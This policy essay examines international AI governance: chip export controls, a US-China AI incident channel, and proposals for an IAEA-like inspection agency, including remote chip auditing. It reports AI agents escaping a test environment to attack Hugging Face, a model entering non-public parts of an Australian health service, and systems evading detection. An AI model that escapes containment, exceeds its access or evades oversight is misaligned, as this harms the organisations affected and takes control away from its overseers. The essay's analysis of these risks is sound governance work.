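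The United States had restricted chip exports to China on its own in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later, and started to bring in Japan and the Netherlands. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China had ordered few H200s, which Bessent took as a sign that it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". If he is right, the controls still constrain China, but they also give it a strong reason to stop relying on imported chips.

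On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. This extension shows how the rules conflict with benefit sharing. A poorer country that built a data centre with American chips might want to rent out spare capacity to cover its costs, and Chinese companies would be obvious customers. The control would limit the country's income as well as China's computing power.

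Washington has also sought partners, through an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. When a journalist asked about the agreement on the day of the new chip rules, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive circles, as reported by Zeng (曾) (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. An agreement on supply chains falls short of a Nuclear Suppliers Group for chips, which would need a common list of banned exports. Mao's reply shows how China can appeal to countries outside such a group by presenting controls as a denial of access.

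### Preparing for an emergency

Klein and Patrick thought countries might find it easier to prepare for AI crises together than to restrict one another. They discuss three models:

- **Finance:** G20 countries created the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, during the financial crisis. It develops standards for large cross-border institutions and works with the International Monetary Fund on early warning exercises, all without a treaty.
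- **Disease:** The WHO opened an intelligence hub in 2021 to help countries monitor outbreaks. Its Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network draws on more than 250 technical institutions.
- **Asteroids:** Governments share observations of objects that might hit Earth and rehearse what they would do. Astronomers have found about 95 percent of those wider than a kilometre, but only 42 percent of those wider than 140 metres, any of which could destroy a city.

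Governments often create such bodies only after a disaster, which is a poor plan for a danger that might be irreversible. The nearest equivalent for AI in 2024 was the OECD's incident tracking, but Klein and Patrick wanted a body with more members that could also respond to incidents. They recognised that experts disagree widely about whether and when AI could threaten human survival, but still favoured preparing, arguing that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies insurance.

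The asteroid comparison supports that argument better than it supports a particular design. An asteroid's path is public and follows known physics, and nobody gains by hiding it, but an AI incident may begin in a military laboratory or in a company that would prefer to hide it. Banks are a closer comparison because they also have reasons to hide problems, but bank supervisors can legally demand information. A warning network for AI would need either similar powers or governments willing to report incidents voluntarily.

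### The US-China incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade talks in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month Donald Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The next day both governments announced an informal dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and an informal communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

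The two sides used different terms for the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term, whereas Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) referred to AI throughout. The difference may only reflect Trump's taste in words, but it would matter more if one side thought the dialogue covered only the most advanced systems.

Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Citing a person involved in the negotiations, Yuyuan Tantian's (玉渊谭天) Chinese commentary *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* attributes the gaps to a lack of time. It lists the unsettled questions: what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report and how quickly,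 what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report. By mid-November the governments had also not said who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A definition matters because an escaped AI agent and a state cyberattack can look much alike to the victim. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. It also mentions that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, a quick explanation from Washington would have been useful. But it is unclear whether the incident would have been serious enough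 to report, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not help Australia.

Before the November round, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and set up a direct way to send alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the more general Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump told NBC that the two favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum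 Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

It is unclear whether officials held the separate AI dialogue. Neither Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks mentions a session or an operating incident channel. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for November. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

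Klein and Patrick's forecast that security cooperation would begin with informal steps has been fairly accurate so far. The incident channel is a confidence-building measure based on the same idea as the Cold War hotline. The statement on military decisions is close to a code of conduct, although neither side has explained how the other could check it. Their forecast about export controls was less accurate. They expected voluntary arrangements among several countries, but the main restrictions still come from Washington.

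American opposition to global governance is a more basic obstacle to their hope for broader cooperation on emergencies. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed dialogue with China but said that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A bilateral channel could still grow into a wider warning network if other countries joined, but the American government has ruled out many of the forms such a network might take.

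## One inspection agency or many institutions

An IAEA for AI would be a single international agency able to inspect advanced AI development and check that developers keep to agreed limits. Klein and Patrick described it as the most frequently cited model for dealing with AI's security risks, but thought it poorly suited to the technology and politically unachievable. Their view of the politics has held up well, but their view of the technology is harder to assess because it depends on how much computing power the best AI models need.

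### What the agency would do

The OpenAI founders who proposed an international inspection agency in May 2023 wanted it to cover any company or government whose AI passed a certain capability threshold. The agency would enforce safety standards, conduct audits and inspections, and restrict deployments that endangered security. The power over deployment goes furthest, because it would let the agency stop a company from releasing a product that the company's own government had allowed.

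Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a fuller version with four institutions. National regulators would require developers to notify them before training a model with more than about 10²⁶ computing operations, and might later require approval. An International AI Agency would turn national rules into common standards, check compliance, and promote research and wider access. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. The United States and its allies would also run a joint project to train the most advanced models.

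The agency's leverage would come from countries' need for new chips. A country that refused inspection could keep the chips it had, but they would be out of date within a few years.

Inspection would come in stages. At first the agency would only compare companies' conduct with their published safety policies. Later it could monitor data centres remotely. In one proposed method, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer suggests that a chip is busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. In the last stage, inspectors would visit only the largest data centres and check a random sample of chips for tampering. Belfield expects this to take years or decades, and points out that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to settle its model inspection agreement.

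### How the real IAEA works

The IAEA has much less power than OpenAI's founders wanted for its AI counterpart. Its inspectors report to a board of thirty-five governments. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the rest for two-year terms. If the board believes a country has broken its obligations, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can then impose sanctions or take military action. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency has neither power itself.

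Inspectors supplied reliable facts throughout the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, but they could not stop the 2015 agreement from breaking down. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed the secret programme in 2002. Inspectors then found violations, the agency's board reported them to the Security Council, and the Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept extensive monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the agency's reports showed that Iran was still complying. Iran later reduced its compliance.

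An AI agency with the IAEA's structure would also be unable to enforce anything against the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, because both have vetoes on the Security Council. And it would have to inspect the countries that are furthest ahead in AI, whereas the NPT requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons but not in the five it recognises as nuclear powers.

The START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's nuclear forces, are a closer precedent for that. But they depended on both governments wanting them to continue. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine.

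### Whether chips can replace uranium

Klein and Patrick's first objection to a single inspection agency is that AI has no equivalent of uranium. Nuclear weapons need scarce materials and large programmes that are difficult to hide, whereas most AI technology spreads easily. Klein and Patrick make an exception for the most advanced chips, and supporters of an agency base their case on those chips.

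It is a good case, though a limited one. According to Belfield, only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making advanced AI chips, while each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between six and fifty-nine manufacturers. Advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a register could cover them without including phones or cars, and reports from six companies would be enough to start it. The largest training run in 2030 would also be hard to hide if, as Belfield thought possible, it needed tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

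The comparison still has limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews forty-three works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One limit it reports is that chips give off no radiation, so inspectors would find hidden chips harder to detect than nuclear material. Another is that, unlike uranium, a trained model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can be copied by anyone who obtains them.

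Newer evidence from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, is more damaging. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Belfield's threshold would not have required Anthropic to give notice of these models.

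Belfield conceded that the design would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly, and expected regulators to raise the threshold over time so that it covered only a few models. Anthropic's figures suggest that regulators would have to lower it instead. A lower threshold would catch more developers every year, and the agency would lose the advantage of watching only five to ten large companies.

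Counting chips would still be useful. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the companies that find better algorithms are probably among those with the most chips. An agency could therefore use a register of chips to decide which developers to inspect. The register wouldn't show how dangerous their models are, so the agency would probably also need to test the models to decide what to restrict. OpenAI's founders implied the need for such tests when they proposed a threshold of capability. However, developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it.

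### Companies, danger and rivalry

Another objection is that private companies lead AI development and have little financial reason to slow down. This complicates inspection but does not rule it out. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which its founders modelled on the IAEA, inspects private chemical plants in its member states. But the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. American drug companies lobbied against inspections in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets, and the United States rejected a proposed method of verification partly for that reason. AI developers have at least as much to lose, since a thief who copied a model's weights would have the whole product.

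Klein and Patrick also thought the danger from AI was less concrete than the danger from nuclear weapons, which had destroyed two cities before governments founded the IAEA. AI's threat to human survival was still theoretical in 2024. Belfield replied that testing would show how dangerous each generation of models was. By September 2026 there was more evidence. Bengio told the Security Council that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. But the evidence has not produced agreement, and Trump was still calling fears about AI a "hoax" that month, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

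The remaining objection is the hardest to answer. It holds that Washington and Beijing are under no pressure to agree comparable to mutual assured destruction, the certainty that a nuclear war would destroy both sides. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed to preserve American dominance, and that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other.

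China could reject Belfield's agency as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. The agency would probably begin with American allies and without China, then use access to chips to persuade others to join. Belfield replies that existing export controls cut China off, while the Secure Chips Agreement would offer it a way to regain access. That is an improvement, but China would still have to accept inspections under rules its rivals had written.

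Some strategists think mutual vulnerability could develop anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, argue that each power could deter the other from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage its AI infrastructure. But a government that expected sabotage might hide its data centres instead of opening them to inspectors. The United States also has little reason to accept limits on a race it expects to win. Trump told the General Assembly that it was leading China "by a lot".

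### The July 2026 incident under each design

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The incident is a useful case because the agents were not yet a product and Hugging Face had no part in testing them.

If an inspection agency had existed, OpenAI would presumably have had to notify both it and the American regulator, and the agency could have warned other members. Auditors with the powers proposed in 2023 could then have examined OpenAI's records and its methods of containing agents. Belfield's data-centre inspectors would have been less useful, because they would check chips for tampering and the chips may have been working properly.

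Stopping the tests would have been harder. OpenAI's founders wanted the agency to be able to restrict deployment, but that power might not cover an internal test. An agency like the real IAEA could only have reported to its board and then to the Security Council, where the United States could veto any action.

The existing regime complex gave no international body a right to immediate notice. The UN's scientific panel described the incident only about two months later. Voluntary disclosure can be even slower. The government learned of the intrusion into the Australian health statistics service only months afterwards, according to a headline carried by The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The new channel between the United States and China might carry future warnings, but only to those two governments.

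Inspection currently depends on national or regional law. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market, though a test inside an American company may fall outside the Act. OpenAI could have stopped its own tests, and the American government may have been able to force it to. In June 2026 the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for eighteen days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

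Both designs would therefore leave the decision to stop largely with the United States, unless it gave an agency powers that the IAEA has never had. The main benefit of an agency would be earlier and more reliable information. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, suggested to the Security Council that companies should have to share full records of what their agents did. This would give outsiders some of that information without the expense of an inspectorate, but they would have to trust that the records were complete.

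### A partial revival

The idea of a single inspection agency had faded by March 2024, as Klein and Patrick noted. In its final report that September, the UN's advisory body recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund and a small UN office, but no such agency. It added that governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated.

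Two years later, AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate. Only five delegations had raised it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September 2026, at France's initiative, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

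Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-wrote the 2023 proposal, but reports of his speech to the Council do not mention an agency. He wanted common standards for testing AI's capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing threats. The standards would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

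Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closer to the older idea. He asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and for common tests and notification of incidents that matter to global security. He also wanted systems that would let states assess the most advanced models and verify one another's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Either a new agency or a network of national institutes could run that verification.

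Governments can adopt shared standards through existing bodies and leave enforcement to their own regulators, while an inspection agency needs its own staff and budget, and the right to enter buildings that governments and companies would rather keep closed. Most of the requests in September were for standards and reporting.

Secretary-General Guterres has also moved away from the nuclear model. He supported an IAEA for AI in 2023, but in September 2026 he called for a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, and in November he asked for one by 2027. That oversight might mean inspectors, or only experts who review what governments choose to submit. One candidate to succeed him has called for nuclear-style rules, which is closer to the original idea of an IAEA for AI.

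The United States opposes even the weaker versions if they look like global control. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Kratsios had already rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Russia's delegate also said in September 2026 that each country should decide its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese report. An agency that relied on the Security Council would therefore face at least two reluctant members with vetoes.

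China sounds more willing. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Council against "digital hegemony", and China called for technology companies to accept public oversight. It is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a Chinese-led group of experts, is more detailed. It recommends learning from the IAEA about checking compliance and responding to emergencies, but it also draws lessons from the climate panel, the WTO and the World Health Organization. China gives up little by supporting oversight while the United States refuses it, so a better test of its willingness would be whether it let foreign inspectors into one of its own data centres.

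### An inspectorate within a regime complex

An inspection agency can be part of a regime complex, as the IAEA is. The NPT sets out what countries have promised, the IAEA inspects, the Security Council can punish violations, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates exports. Belfield's design also has several institutions, and its agency would grow out of the AI summits and a network of national safety institutes.

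The conflict is over chips, because if countries could buy advanced chips only with the agency's approval, a fund that bought computing power for poor countries would need that approval too. The agency would in practice have authority over other institutions, which a regime complex is supposed to avoid. Belfield accepts that critics could find this unfair, as they do the NPT's division between countries that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. Governments could keep the agency's reports separate from export decisions, but the agency would then lose its main way to persuade countries to join.

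A more modest inspectorate could start by investigating incidents. After an escape like the one in July, the developer's government could invite a standing team of foreign experts to examine the records and publish what they found. The United States would still have to agree, but only to one investigation at a time. The team would not need to count chips or choose a training threshold, so better algorithms would not make it obsolete. But it would arrive only after something had gone wrong, and supporters of an IAEA for AI want inspectors mainly to prevent the first disaster.
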